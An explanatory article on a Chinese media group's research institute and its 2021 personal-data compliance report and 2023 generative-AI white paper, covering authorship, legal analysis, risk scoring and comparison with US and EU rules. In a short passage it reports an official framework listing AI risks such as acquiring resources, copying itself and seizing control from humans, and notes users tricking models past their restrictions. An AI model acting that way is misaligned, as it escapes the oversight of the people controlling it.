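# Nancai Compliance Technology Research Institute's reports on AI governance in China

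## The institute, its owner and its 2021 report on personal data

The Nancai Compliance Technology Research Institute (南财合规科技研究院) is a research unit of Southern Finance, the media group in Guangdong province that publishes the newspaper 21st Century Business Herald. It writes Chinese-language reports that explain new technology rules to companies, first on personal data and later on generative AI (models that produce text, images, audio or video). The reports focus on compliance, which means meeting legal duties and being able to show that they have been met. "Nancai" (南财) is short for Southern Finance, whose full Chinese name is 南方财经全媒体集团. The 2021 report uses the institute's longer name, 南方财经全媒体集团合规科技研究院.

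Southern Finance dates from 17 November 2016, when it took over the financial media businesses of two Guangdong organisations, Nanfang Media Group and Guangdong Radio and Television Station. In *China's First Omnimedia Group* (2016), the Information Office of Guangdong Provincial Government listed the group's core businesses as "media", "data" and "transactions" and named Bloomberg as the rival to match. Shen Haixiong, who headed the province's publicity department, also told the group to safeguard China's financial information security and compete for a say in international standards. 21st Century Business Herald, a business paper founded as a weekly in 2001, joined the group on the day it opened.

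The institute therefore advises companies while its sister newspaper reports on them. In 2015 China's media regulator closed the newspaper's website for extorting money through news coverage, and officials also faulted the site for mixing its editorial and business sides. Nothing connects the institute with that affair, but it is a reason to ask who pays for the institute's work and whether the institute sells services to the companies it writes for. Neither answer can be established. The institute's founding date can't be established either, but it existed by August 2021, when it put its name to a report.

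The 2021 report deals with China's Personal Information Protection Law (PIPL), which the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress passed on 20 August 2021 and which took effect on 1 November. The preface to a handbook from Hong Kong's privacy regulator, PCPD (2021), describes it as the country's first dedicated and comprehensive law on the subject. Under Article 60 of the PIPL, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, coordinates enforcement, and other ministries supervise within their own fields. The Cyberspace Administration and other agencies later issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which set duties for companies that offer generative AI to the public in China and have been in force since 15 August 2023. The institute covered generative AI in a white paper that year.

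### Who wrote the report

南方财经全媒体集团合规科技研究院's *个人信息保护法企业合规启示报告* (roughly, "Lessons of the Personal Information Protection Law for Corporate Compliance") has two parts of about 35 pages each. The credits are dated August 2021, and part two quotes an official who spoke at a government briefing on 24 August, four days after the vote on the law, so the report came out within about a week of that briefing. The institute presumably had much of it ready while the bill was still going through its readings.

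The report credits Zhang Yating, Wang Jun and Guo Meiting as its researchers and writers. At least the first two were working reporters, since the reference lists include five news articles by Zhang or Wang, on subjects such as the second draft of the bill and the lawsuits over face recognition in Guangdong. In the preface, the institute describes its work in a journalist's terms, as following the legislation, the regulators and public opinion.

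The report acknowledges seven outsiders. Four are practising lawyers, three of them partners in their firms. The others are the chief executive of a Beijing technology company, the deputy head of a testing laboratory at the China Electronics Standardization Institute, and a scholar at China University of Political Science and Law. Zhou Hui, an associate researcher at the Institute of Law of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, gave academic guidance. The credits don't show what each of them contributed. Lawyers sell advice on these questions, so they may benefit from the report's emphasis on how much companies now have to do.

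Like Southern Finance, Legal Daily, the newspaper of the Communist Party's Central Political and Legal Affairs Commission, has a compliance research arm. Its research institute for company lawyers publishes a compliance blue book with the law firm Fangda. *2020-2021中国年度企业合规蓝皮书* (韩, 尹 and colleagues, 2023) credits Fangda's compliance team as lead author, whereas at Southern Finance reporters did the writing with help from lawyers.

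The institute keeps the copyright to the report. Anyone who reprints or excerpts it must credit the institute by its full name, and the institute forbids commercial reprinting in the original form without that credit. It also forbids distorting the contents and threatens legal action against offenders.

### Part one: consent and algorithms

Part one opens with the law's history. A State Council office commissioned research on a bill in 2003, and scholars finished a draft in 2005, but the project then stalled. For most of the next decade, the rules on personal data were scattered across other statutes. Zhou Hanhua, a deputy director of the same Institute of Law, drafted a new expert version in 2017 at the request of a legislative commission and the internet regulator. The bill entered the legislature's plan in 2018 and had its first reading in October 2020.

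Article 4 of 全国人民代表大会常务委员会's *中华人民共和国个人信息保护法* (2021), the official text of the finished law, defines personal information as any recorded information about an identified or identifiable person, excluding anonymised information. The institute carefully distinguishes anonymised data from de-identified data. Someone who holds de-identified data can still identify the people concerned by combining the data with other information, so the data remain personal information and the law still applies. Anonymised data must be impossible to trace back to a person and impossible to restore. The distinction matters a good deal for anyone who wants to train an algorithm on such data.

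Part one centres on the rule of notice and consent, which requires a company to tell people what it will do with their information and obtain their agreement, unless one of the law's exceptions applies. The researchers acknowledge that this works badly. They cite a foreign estimate that a user who read every privacy policy they encountered would spend 244 hours a year doing so, or about 40 minutes a day; skimming would still take 154 hours. Many apps offer only an "agree" button, and a user who declines cannot use the service. Once the data pass to third parties, the user may not know who holds them.

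The researchers recommend better notice, given in layers. A company should first explain who is collecting the information, what information is collected and what the collecting tool does. It should then explain the automated processing that will follow, including the uncertainties and risks. The form of consent should match the sensitivity of the data and the setting. This is sensible as far as it goes, but it gives users more text to read, and the researchers say that users do not read such text.

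The PIPL covers algorithms under "automated decision-making", in which software profiles people and then decides what to show or charge them. The abuse that most interested the Chinese public in 2021 was 大数据杀熟, literally "killing regulars with big data", in which a platform uses what it knows about customers to charge them more. Article 24 forbids unreasonable differences in price and other terms of trade. The institute points out that the Anti-Monopoly Law already barred discriminatory pricing, but only by companies with a dominant market position. The PIPL's rule also applies to small companies. 段, 蔡 and colleagues (2021) also noted the final text's emphasis on the price rule in *聚光灯下的新篇章*, a commentary from the law firm Han Kun. They expected the law to have far-reaching effects on AI and self-driving cars.

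The researchers argue that an algorithm reflects its designer's intentions, so a platform cannot avoid responsibility for the risk by calling the algorithm neutral technology. Part of that responsibility applies in advance, because Article 55 requires a company to assess the impact on personal information before it starts automated decision-making, and to keep a record.

For companies this becomes a short set of tasks:

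- tell users in the privacy policy that their data will feed profiling and personalised content, and obtain their consent;
- provide an obvious way to switch personalisation off, delete the related data when a user does so, and offer a channel for complaints;
- collect no more than the purpose needs, bearing in mind that a rule of March 2021 on common types of app leaves device information and advertising identifiers off its list of necessary data.

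The researchers doubt that the duty will be easy to enforce. "Transparent" and "fair" mean different things to different people, and the law does not explain further how to meet either standard. They suggest that outsiders might supervise how platforms set their algorithms' rules, but do not develop the idea.

### Part two: from a legal duty to advice

Part two of the institute's report lists eight compliance risks: higher costs, sensitive personal information, heavier duties for very large platforms, transfers of data abroad, overlapping enforcement, public-interest lawsuits, the overlap with competition law, and the balance between protection and economic growth. The last is more a policy question than a risk to a company. For most of the others, the researchers state the legal duty, describe recent enforcement or related rules, and finish with "compliance points" (合规要点).

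The PIPL classes facial data as sensitive because it is biometric information, so stricter rules apply. Under Article 26, anyone who installs cameras or identification equipment in a public place must need them for public security and must put up a prominent sign. Using the images for another purpose requires the person's separate consent, given for that use alone. The report also notes that a national standards committee released a draft standard on face recognition for comment in April 2021, and that in July the Supreme People's Court listed seven situations in which handling facial data infringes a person's rights.

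The researchers then describe the case, in which the authorities in Ningbo, a city in Zhejiang province, fined 20 property developers a total of 2.03 million yuan over facial data. They conclude that a company that puts up a sign but does not obtain the customer's consent can still be fined.

The first compliance point is general advice to keep watching the rules, but it includes a useful detail for companies that sell security systems to housing estates. The Supreme People's Court had already ruled out face recognition as the only way for residents to get in. The second point, which comes directly from Ningbo, is that companies should give up blanket consent. An app may need several consent screens, including a separate box for the user to tick on the page that uses face recognition. The third is to leave people a real choice. A company may not make a service conditional on a face scan unless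 the service cannot work without one, and may not bundle that permission with others.

The advice follows from the case, but the case is weak evidence for it. The Ningbo fines came before the PIPL took effect, so they show how local officials already viewed consent, but not how anyone would enforce the new law. They were also small, at roughly 100,000 yuan per developer on average. KPMG's *建立健全个人信息保护管理体系* (2021), a company guide from the same month, gives the PIPL's maximum fine as 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's turnover, so a developer that relied on the Ningbo fines would have badly underestimated the possible penalty.

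The report's plainest statement about AI is a single sentence on medical data. The institute advises a company that trains an AI algorithm on patients' personal information to check that the patients have given sufficient informed consent or that the data have gone through sufficient desensitisation (脱敏), a loose term for masking or removing identifying details. Treating these as alternatives is risky because, by the institute's account in part one, de-identified data are still personal information, and only anonymised data fall outside the law. A hospital supplier that masked names but did not obtain consent could still be handling sensitive information without a legal basis. The institute does not say how much desensitisation is sufficient, which a company would need to know before training a model.

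Article 62 provides for special standards on new technologies, and the researchers expect further national rules on face recognition and AI, which they tell companies to prepare for. They also describe techniques that might let companies share data without exposing it, such as federated learning, in which each party trains a model on its own data and passes on only the results. They cite a forecast that revenue from such services in China could reach 10 to 20 billion yuan within three years, and say it is unclear whether there will be enough computing power for complex uses.

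The researchers complain that enforcement is a case of "nine dragons governing the waters", a Chinese idiom for too many authorities in charge of one thing. The internet regulator, the industry ministry, the police and the market regulator had each run campaigns against apps, with different priorities and standards that companies found hard to discern. The researchers also warn that a company will hardly ever win a public-interest lawsuit, which prosecutors and consumer bodies can bring on behalf of many people, and that a settlement is the best it can hope for. They therefore advise companies to consider, while designing their safeguards, whether those safeguards would serve as evidence in court.

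### Cost against protection

The institute puts rising costs first among the eight risks. Companies will have to know what personal information they hold, where it is stored and who receives it, and answer requests to see, correct, move or delete it. Passing data to another company requires separate consent from each person, and some legislators had objected during the third reading that this would hinder the flow of data. To indicate the scale of the costs, the institute cites figures for the European Union's data protection regulation. A Forbes report put the extra costs for the 500 largest American companies at 7.8 billion dollars, and PwC found that 68% of companies expected to spend between 1 and 10 million dollars. The institute does not estimate the costs in China or quantify the benefits to individuals.

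However, the report treats the protection of individuals as a minimum that the digital economy should meet as it grows, and it does not conclude that the law is too strict. The researchers also note that strict protection can help the strongest companies. In 2021 JD.com, Taobao and Douyin began to encrypt or mask customers' details in the orders they passed to merchants. This lowered the risk of leaks, but each platform used its own encryption, so the merchants and software firms that depended on them had to adapt to every one. The new right to move one's data to another company might reduce the large companies' advantage, but it might not, since people unsure about a small firm's security may prefer to leave their data with a large one.

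The report takes its proposed solution from Zhou Hanhua, the scholar who drafted the 2017 version. He argues that companies have a strong incentive to use personal information and a much weaker one to protect it, so a law made up only of bans and orders will work poorly. He wants the law to strengthen companies' internal governance and to make data protection part of the security work they already need for their own sake. This argument suits the institute, which publishes compliance guides. It also depends on companies' interests being close enough to their users', and the Ningbo developers, who had something to gain from scanning their customers' faces, are a difficult case for it.

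## The 2023 white paper: its account of generative AI and the risks

The institute wrote its 2023 white paper, *中国AI治理的独立思考——生成式人工智能发展与监管白皮书* ("Independent Thinking on China's AI Governance: White Paper on the Development and Regulation of Generative AI"), with the Chinese law firm Guantao (观韬中茂). Guantao announced the paper on its website and published it there in five instalments.

The white paper's exact publication date is unknown. The first instalment describes Meta's announcement of Llama 2, a language model that companies could use for free, as recent, and that announcement came on 18 July 2023. The fifth instalment says regulators issued the Interim Measures on 13 July. The white paper therefore came out in the second half of July at the earliest, and probably not much later.

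The white paper credits ten people. Three of them, Wang Yuwei (王渝伟), Yang Xinru (杨欣如) and Zhou Dan (周丹), also signed Guantao's announcement, so they presumably work for the firm. As in 2021, lawyers helped to describe risks on which they sell advice. Wang Jun is also credited on the 2021 report. The credits include thanks to three further contributors but don't show who wrote what.

*学科动态专题报道* (2025), a digest from a Chinese university library, lists the white paper's four parts: development, risk, lessons from abroad, and Chinese practice. The white paper deliberately puts development before risk, because it calls development the "first perspective" of Chinese AI governance and treats controlling risk as the minimum requirement.

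### The industry in mid-2023

王, 杨 and colleagues divide the industry into four layers in *生成式AI发展与监管白皮书(一)*. The data layer covers supplying, analysing and labelling data, and the computing layer consists of data centres, servers and AI chips. The third layer is the models, and the fourth is the commercial applications that generate text, sound, images or video. The authors think this last layer will determine whether the technology creates any value.

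For the model layer, the white paper lists more than 30 Chinese models. Some came from big internet and technology companies, such as Baidu's Wenxin Yiyan, Alibaba's Tongyi Qianwen and Huawei's Pangu, and others from specialist firms such as Zhipu AI and iFlytek. Universities and state-backed laboratories also built models, as did companies with narrower uses in mind, such as NetEase Youdao for teaching and the carmaker Li Auto for its in-car assistant. The list was partial even then, as a mapping study that the white paper cites counted 79 Chinese models with at least a billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training) by 28 May 2023.

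The applications fall into six groups and 16 uses. In the announcement *观韬中茂重磅发布《中国AI治理的独立思考》*, 王, 杨 and 周 name only five groups: office software, social media and entertainment, marketing, home assistants and healthcare. The first instalment mentions finance among the popular fields, so finance is probably the sixth. Marketing alone includes customer service, recommendations, livestreams with virtual presenters and advertisement planning. A few companies developed their own models for such purposes, but most connected an existing model to a product they already had.

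The 2023 white paper judged Chinese models far from ready for commercial use. It contrasted this with American adoption, citing a survey by the web company GoDaddy in which 38% of 1,003 small American businesses had tried generative AI in recent months. It included no comparable Chinese survey, so the contrast rests largely on impression. The paper also predicted a shortage of chips, because American export controls had cut off Nvidia's A100 and H100, and a shortage of good training data. Because different developers' algorithms were becoming alike, it expected differences in model quality to come from data.

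This account describes the industry in one summer, and it went out of date quickly. According to *生成式人工智能应用发展报告（2025）* (2025), a Chinese survey of the field, 538 generative AI services had completed the official filing procedure by the end of August 2025, and another 263 applications or functions had registered. The same survey put the number of users in June 2025 at 515 million, more than double the figure six months earlier. The four layers are still a usable outline, but the list of models and the assessment of their commercial readiness no longer describe the industry.

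### Copyright, competition and algorithms

The white paper sorts the risks into four classes: intellectual property and competition, algorithms, data security and personal information, and ethics. *生成式AI发展与监管白皮书(二)*, by 王, 杨 and colleagues, covers the first two.

Copyright problems can arise from a model's training data or its output. A developer may copy or alter protected texts and pictures without permission to train a model on them. The white paper cites a picture agency that sued the maker of an AI drawing tool over millions of images. It states without qualification that commercial use of a generative model goes beyond fair use, but it cites no ruling for this.

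On outputs, the 2023 white paper first discusses whether generated text or pictures count as "works", a status that earlier Chinese judgments had reserved for the creations of human authors. It then says that output may infringe someone's rights even if it is not a work, as long as it is substantially similar to the original. If so, whether the output is a work matters for who owns it but hardly affects whether it infringes. The paper's practical observations are more useful: a close copy is more likely when the model has learned from little text or when the user's prompt is very narrow and precise.

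Training data of unknown origin can contain trade secrets, and employees can leak their own company's secrets by pasting confidential material into a chatbot. An advertising slogan may be too short for copyright to protect, but a company that uses a generated slogan close to a rival's may still violate competition law by causing confusion. A company may also compete unfairly if it trains a model on unlawfully scraped data and its product then replaces the one the data came from.

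The antitrust part is weaker. The white paper warns that companies could use AI to collude on prices, but its example is of a single company that studies its customers' habits and sets prices to match, with no agreement between competitors. This is much closer to the price discrimination that the institute had already discussed in 2021. A compliance officer would need different safeguards against collusion and price discrimination.

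The class of algorithm risks has four parts, each with an invented case:

- Opacity: a company notices that its model keeps recommending content that favours one group, and it cannot tell whether the algorithm or the training data is at fault.
- Discrimination: a customer-service model with a racial or gender bias gives some customers worse answers.
- Automated decisions: a health insurer's model ignores a patient's medical history or the severity of the illness and wrongly rejects the claim.
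- Distortion: a user relies on false output for a business decision, loses money and holds the provider responsible.

The insurance case would fit almost any automated system. Distortion is the risk most particular to generative AI, and the authors suggest that it may prove the most important problem in the history of the technology. They mostly attribute it to errors in the data or to people who deliberately evade supervision, though they add that a model with weak reasoning will invent things more often. But a language model produces likely continuations of a text, so it can make false statements even after training on accurate data.

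### Training data, borders and children

王, 杨 and colleagues name three sources of training data in *生成式AI发展与监管白皮书(三)*. A developer may use data its own business has accumulated over the years, the type and quality of which depend on what the business does. It may scrape public websites, which was becoming harder as sites put up technical barriers and rules against it. Or it may use free or paid collections from third parties, such as Common Crawl, a huge free archive of web pages, and research datasets from universities and companies in several countries.

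Some of this material comes from abroad, so the authors consider cross-border questions unavoidable in training. They also arise when the service is running, because most Chinese providers at the time relied on someone else's model, often on foreign servers. In one of the authors' examples, a company in mainland China connects to a North American supplier whose servers are in India. Whatever the company's users type then leaves China, and the answers sent back may be subject to India's rules.

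The authors find four uncertainties here.

The first risk concerns the supplier. OpenAI did not offer its services in mainland China, so it was unclear what recourse a Chinese company would have if it used them anyway and its data leaked. A company that reached a foreign model through an unapproved private line also broke telecommunications rules, and one that sold such access risked prosecution for running an illegal business.

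The timing of the export rules also causes difficulty. Chinese law requires a company to act before it sends data abroad, for instance by undergoing a security assessment or signing a standard contract. A company that selects the data itself can screen them and limit what goes out. But if users type straight into a foreign model through the company's website, the company cannot know in advance what they will enter or how much personal information will leave the country in total. The right legal procedure depends partly on that total. This seems the strongest point in the instalment, because the difficulty arises from the fact that users can type anything, and better paperwork would not remove it.

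Consent is difficult for the same reason. The PIPL requires separate consent before personal information goes abroad, and companies usually get this consent through a pop-up box. To ask properly, they would have to say which information will be exported, but in an open conversation they don't know. The last uncertainty is foreign export control. OpenAI's terms placed its services under American export rules, which can cover software, data and technology as well as goods. The white paper therefore leaves open whether even a model's answers might need to comply.

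"Important data", a category that Chinese law protects more strictly, creates a further difficulty. The white paper criticises the criteria for this category as still unclear in 2023. A company could, without noticing, feed a model so much ordinary data that the total became important data. If the model were foreign, the company would already have exported that data.

The instalment describes three incidents in which a large South Korean company's information about semiconductor equipment, production yields and a meeting leaked through a chatbot. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, SoftBank and other companies had banned their staff from using such tools.

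On personal information, the authors compare a chatbot to a customer hotline. An ordinary app has a form with known fields, but callers to a hotline may say anything, so the company can't list beforehand what it will collect. The authors also reject the common argument that training on users' conversations is justified because it improves the service. In their view, this argument confuses what the company needs to train its model with what the user needs to get an answer, and it fails the PIPL's test of necessity. Once a person's details are in the training data, anyone who asks the right question may obtain them, which the authors liken to publishing them.

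A model also makes it hard to answer people's requests to see, correct or delete their information, because systems usually store whole conversations and don't file the personal details separately. Deletion is harder still, because a developer can't fully remove information that a model has already learned. The authors say the developer can only filter the data or retrain the model to minimise the information's effect on the output. They don't say whether a regulator would accept this as deletion.

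According to the white paper, a provider should first decide whether it needs children's data at all. If its service is not meant for children but might occasionally collect their information, for example in a medical emergency, it should say so in its privacy policy and obtain valid consent. If it doesn't need the data, it should use technical and organisational means to prevent accidental collection. The white paper gives the example of a ten-year-old who clicks on an advertisement, arrives at a chatbot and types in a name. The system can't tell the child's age, so it collects the information anyway. The white paper adds that OpenAI was aware of the problem and had taken no further steps, perhaps because it doubted that age checks worked.

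Under the PIPL, a provider needs a parent's or guardian's consent to handle the data of a child under 14, but it has to know the user's age before it can ask, and checking everyone's age means collecting more personal information from everyone. The passage also deals almost entirely with children who use a chatbot. For children whose details are already in scraped web pages, often because an adult posted them, there is no obvious point at which anyone could ask for consent. The passage does not discuss how the service might affect a child either, although the Interim Measures, as the library's digest summarises them, require providers to guard against minors becoming over-reliant on generative AI or addicted to it.

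### What the classification leaves out

No instalment covers ethics, the fourth class of risk. 王 and colleagues describe it in one line of the announcement as bias, stereotypes and discrimination. Discrimination is already one of the algorithm risks, so the ethics class adds little.

The white paper's omissions are easier to see next to an official list of risks, the *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0*. TC260, China's national standards committee for cybersecurity, released the framework in September 2024, a little over a year after the white paper. The framework separates risks inherent in the technology, which arise from models, data and systems, from risks in its use, which it divides into cyberspace, real-world, cognitive and ethical risks. It covers much of what the white paper does, including opaque algorithms, biased output, unlawful data collection and employees who type internal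 information into a chatbot.

But TC260 goes much further. It warns that AI could greatly reduce the skill a non-expert needs to design or obtain nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and that attackers could use it to find and exploit software flaws automatically. It also lists propaganda and interference in other countries' affairs. Its ethical risks include AI acquiring resources on its own, copying itself and trying to seize control from humans. *人工智能伦理风险与治理研究* (2025), a later study from the Chinese government-linked institute 中国电子信息产业发展研究院, lists loss of control as one of five main types of ethical risk.

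None of the five instalments discusses loss of control or weapons. 王, 杨 and colleagues come closest in *生成式AI发展与监管白皮书(四)*, where they remark that generative AI had caused panic about unknown risks. They then turn to false information, privacy, data security and bias. Misuse gets slightly more attention. The data instalment mentions users who might have a model write a virus or code for attacking websites, and users who trick a model into breaking its own restrictions. It treats both as something for developers to consider and does not indicate how large the harm might be.

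The white paper did have a narrower purpose. *生成式AI发展与监管白皮书(五)*, by 王, 杨 and colleagues, addresses developers of commercial applications, and a company adding a chatbot to its office software in 2023 faced a greater risk from a copyright suit than from a model that replicated itself. Article 2 of the Interim Measures also limits the law's scope, exempting organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. For these developers, the white paper is in places more useful than TC260's framework, which has no section on competition law and has much less on how a company should answer a request to delete someone's data.

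That defence works well for loss of control but less well for misuse, since anyone who opens a chatbot to the public has to decide how it should respond when a user asks for help with a weapon or a cyberattack. It doesn't excuse the thin treatment of prohibited content at all. The Interim Measures make a provider responsible for generated content as if it had produced the content itself, which is a very practical risk for a Chinese company. The instalments contain little more on this than a warning, in the passage on distortion, that regulators may punish a company whose model produces illegal material.

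## The 2023 white paper: its advice to developers and its view of regulation

After describing four classes of risk, the white paper gives developers of commercial applications a procedure for managing them. In the fifth instalment, Wang and colleagues argue that regulators and investors look at how an AI company governs its risks, and that a company must have this governance in place before it can use generative AI well.

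### Four steps

The procedure runs as follows:

1. Identify the risks. The developer works out where they come from, for example intellectual property, algorithms, data security or personal information.
2. Measure them. The developer estimates how much damage each risk would do and how likely it is, and combines the two into a score.
3. Choose responses. The white paper offers six kinds, which it calls modules: contracts, internal policies, technical limits, data governance, continuing tests and evaluation, and transparency.
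4. Fix the controls. The developer turns the chosen responses into specific checkpoints in its own work.

The fifth instalment names the six modules without explaining them, but the risks in the earlier instalments suggest what each could contain. A contract with a model's supplier could settle who pays if the output infringes copyright. An internal policy could forbid staff to paste company secrets into a chatbot, and a technical limit could block requests for close copies of a well-known picture. Data governance would include checking where training data came from. Tests might reveal that a customer-service model gives some groups worse answers, and transparency might mean telling users that their words go to a server abroad. The instalment leaves such details to the company, whereas the institute's 2021 report specified where app makers should put a separate consent box.

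### Scoring two risks

The second step uses the formula risk ≈ impact × likelihood. The instalments don't apply it to a case, so this example is invented. A company that runs an image generator worries that, in the coming year, a picture agency might sue over the training images or users' uploaded photos might leak.

| Risk (invented figures) | Impact | Likelihood in a year | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
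| Copyright claim | 2 million yuan | 10% | 200,000 yuan |
| Data leak, first estimate | 5 million yuan | 3% | 150,000 yuan |
| Data leak, revised estimate | 5 million yuan | 5% | 250,000 yuan |
| Unknown risk | no estimate | no estimate | none |

On the first estimates, the copyright claim scores higher, so the company deals with it first. If the security team then raises the likelihood of a leak from 3% to 5%, the order reverses, because the two scores are equal at 4%. Few companies could tell 3% from 5% by their own experience, since ten years without a leak would be consistent with either estimate. If each year's chance is independent, a company with a 3% annual risk has a 74% chance of going ten years without a leak, and one with a 5% risk has a 60% chance.

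The copyright figure is no more reliable, since a company that uses someone else's model may not know which pictures the supplier trained it on. *Framing Risk* (2023), a chapter of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, notes that a model's developer may not be open about how it measured risk, and that its methods may not match those of the company using the model. Murphy and Matthews (2026), in *Making AI Risk Assessment More Objective*, argue that organisations still depend heavily on subjective scores for likelihood and impact.

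Multiplication also hides the size of a loss. An event with a 0.1% chance of costing 200 million yuan scores 200,000 yuan, the same as the copyright claim, though the larger loss might bankrupt the company.

In their announcement of the white paper, 王 and colleagues also tell developers to watch for unknown risks. The formula can't score these because the developer would have to estimate the impact and likelihood of an event nobody has yet described. A missing score doesn't mean a score of zero, and NIST likewise cautions that a risk nobody can measure properly isn't necessarily high or low. But a developer that spends its budget in order of score will spend nothing on unknown risks, so it needs to set aside some staff time to look for them. 王 and colleagues mention unknown risks under the first step but offer no way to include them in the second.

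### What the advice takes from NIST

Much of the wording of the second step comes from *Govern*, part of NIST's Playbook, an online companion to the framework that suggests practical actions. *Govern* describes a typical method as the "multiplication, or qualitative combination, of measured or estimated impact and likelihood", followed by the formula. The sentence in the fifth instalment is a close translation, including the ≈ sign, and mainly adds that the developer does the scoring.

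The next sentence in the instalment, on how unrealistic expectations about risk can waste scarce resources, is translated from *Framing Risk*. The announcement's remark that trying to remove all negative risk can backfire is also translated from it. NIST's reason is that "not all incidents and failures can be eliminated". The Chinese version replaces "failures" with "risks", which makes the reason almost circular: a company shouldn't try to remove every risk because it can't.

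The English almost certainly came first. NIST published the framework in January 2023, and the Playbook's references for this passage include a web page that NIST consulted that month. Neither the fifth instalment nor the announcement credits NIST for the three sentences. The authors did not entirely conceal the source, since 王 and colleagues describe both the framework and the Playbook in the fourth instalment, and the fifth refers back to that description.

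Beyond those sentences, the evidence of borrowing is weak. NIST organises risk management into four functions (govern, map, measure and manage), and the white paper also has four steps, but many industries routinely identify, measure and treat risks, and NIST itself drew on an international standard, ISO 31000. *Manage*, another part of NIST's Playbook, recommends data controls, restrictions on output, testing and documentation. The six modules include similar measures, but the wording differs.

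The instalments' omissions matter more to a developer. In the Playbook, the sentence after the formula places the score on a scale, such as red, amber and green, and NIST expects a company to decide how much risk it is willing to bear. The instalments contain no scale and no limit, so a developer can rank its risks but can't tell when one is too high. In *Framing Risk*, NIST warns against chasing zero risk, but in the same part it also calls for a company to stop developing and deploying a system that presents unacceptable risks, for example when severe harm is already occurring, until it can manage them. The instalments repeat the warning but omit the call to stop, which makes their advice more permissive than NIST's.

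### A database of incidents

Wang and colleagues also suggest a database of incidents in which commercial generative AI caused or could have caused harm. Developers would study past cases to prevent similar ones or limit the damage, as people in aviation and computer security already do. The announcement calls this an industry practice worth borrowing but doesn't name an existing database.

The proposal was very probably modelled on the AI Incident Database, a public collection run by the Responsible AI Collaborative. The database's entry in the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* makes the same comparison with aviation and computer security as the proposal, and states the same purpose in nearly the same words. The collection began with more than 1,000 reports, on events as different as a self-driving car killing a pedestrian and a face recognition system causing the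 arrest of an innocent person. Anyone can submit a report. The Chinese proposal is narrower because it covers only commercial uses of generative AI.

Such a database would help with the formula's main weakness, because developers could base their estimates on real cases. To estimate likelihoods, they would also need to know how many companies ran similar products, since ten leaks among 20 companies would suggest a much higher risk than ten among 20,000. The instalments don't cover who would run the database or why a company would report its own failures to it.

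### The United States, the EU and China

The white paper compares China's approach with those of the United States and the European Union. In the announcement, 王 and colleagues write that the United States had no federal or state law on generative AI and guided companies mainly through the NIST framework. They see this as typical of a country that encourages new technology and wants to keep its lead. They call the European Union "somewhat conservative" (略显保守).

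The fourth instalment explains the EU's AI Act in the draft that the European Parliament adopted in June 2023. The draft sorted AI systems into four tiers by the harm they might do to health, safety or basic rights. It banned systems with unacceptable risk, such as predictive policing. High-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, had to meet strict requirements before they went on sale. Limited-risk systems, such as chatbots, had to make users aware they were dealing with a machine. Minimal-risk systems, such as spam filters, could be used freely. According to the instalment, the great majority of AI in the EU falls into this last tier.

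王 and colleagues base their view that China increasingly puts development first on the Interim Measures. They point out that the final text, unlike the April 2023 draft, has a separate chapter on developing and governing the technology. The chapter encourages independent innovation in algorithms, frameworks and chips, the sharing of computing power, and public platforms for training data. The announcement also mentions exemptions from liability and the search for new applications.

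Outside scholars have also noticed the change. Kawashima (2025), in *中国生成AI規制における「規制と技術革新」の均衡点*, examines the balance between regulation and innovation in these rules. The paper describes the April draft as heavily weighted towards control and the July text as an abrupt turn towards innovation. Zhang (2024), in *The Promise and Perils of China’s Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, goes further, arguing that the Interim Measures and similar Chinese rules give the public little protection and mainly help the industry by conveying information and coordinating the parties involved. The white paper therefore seems right about the direction the rules moved between April and July.

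Yet the same Measures impose many duties on anyone who offers a service to the public. According to the fifth instalment, providers must use training data and base models from lawful sources, respect intellectual property, have consent or another legal basis for personal information, and work to make their data more truthful, accurate, objective and diverse. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance* (2026) adds content review, a complaints procedure and safeguards for minors. Some services must also complete an official filing, and where applicable a security assessment, before launch. According to the consultancy Asia Growth Partners, providers must also label generated content and keep it in line with socialist core values.

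For a public chatbot, China's rules in 2023 were arguably stricter than those of the United States or the EU's draft. According to the white paper, no American law at the time dealt specifically with chatbots. The EU's draft would have required the operator to tell users that they were talking to a machine, and would have placed further duties on the supplier of the underlying model. In China, the operator might have had to file before launch, and had to prevent the chatbot from giving politically unacceptable answers.

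That makes it hard to accept another claim in the fifth instalment. 王 and colleagues describe the US as having basically no restrictions and the EU as having many, put China between them, and conclude that it is better placed to balance safety and innovation, but they offer no evidence for this. It is also unclear where control of political content, a large part of what a Chinese provider has to do, fits on a single scale from loose to strict. The instalment's slogan of "two-wheel drive" (双轮驱动), meaning development and governance together, describes the Measures better than "development first" does.

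The 2023 white paper also says that technology should be neutral and that regulation helps it develop well. In 2021 the institute was more critical of platforms that called their algorithms neutral.

### How the rules have changed since 2023

The EU has since adopted its AI Act and then delayed part of it. *欧盟《人工智能法》合规与风险防控研究报告* (Wang Zhipeng and Qu Guangyi, 2026), a compliance guide for Chinese companies, gives the new dates from an amendment that the European Parliament and the Council approved in June 2026. The duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, in fields such as hiring and credit scoring, will apply from 2 December 2027, and those for high-risk AI built into products such as medical devices will apply from 2 August 2028.

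The delay makes the EU look less cautious than it did in 2023, but it affects only one tier. The bans have applied since February 2025 and the transparency duties since August 2026. The amendment also added bans on AI that produces child sexual abuse material and on AI that produces intimate images of real people without their consent. Both take effect on 2 December 2026. The highest fine in the final Act is 35 million euros or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, down from 40 million euros or 7% in the draft that the white paper describes.

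The description of the United States is more outdated, because states have begun to legislate. In September 2025, for example, California enacted a law that requires the largest developers of advanced models to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. At the federal level, NIST says it is revising its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023). In a July 2025 plan, the White House told the agency to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. The white paper had treated false information as a central risk of generative AI.

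China still has no general AI law. The fifth instalment noted that the State Council's 2023 legislative plan included a draft AI law, and the National People's Congress put AI legislation in its plans for 2025 and 2026, but Legal 500 reports that no official draft has appeared. Instead, a 2025 amendment to the Cybersecurity Law added Article 20, which commits the state to supporting AI innovation while strengthening ethical rules, risk prevention and security supervision. The article creates no detailed duties for companies.

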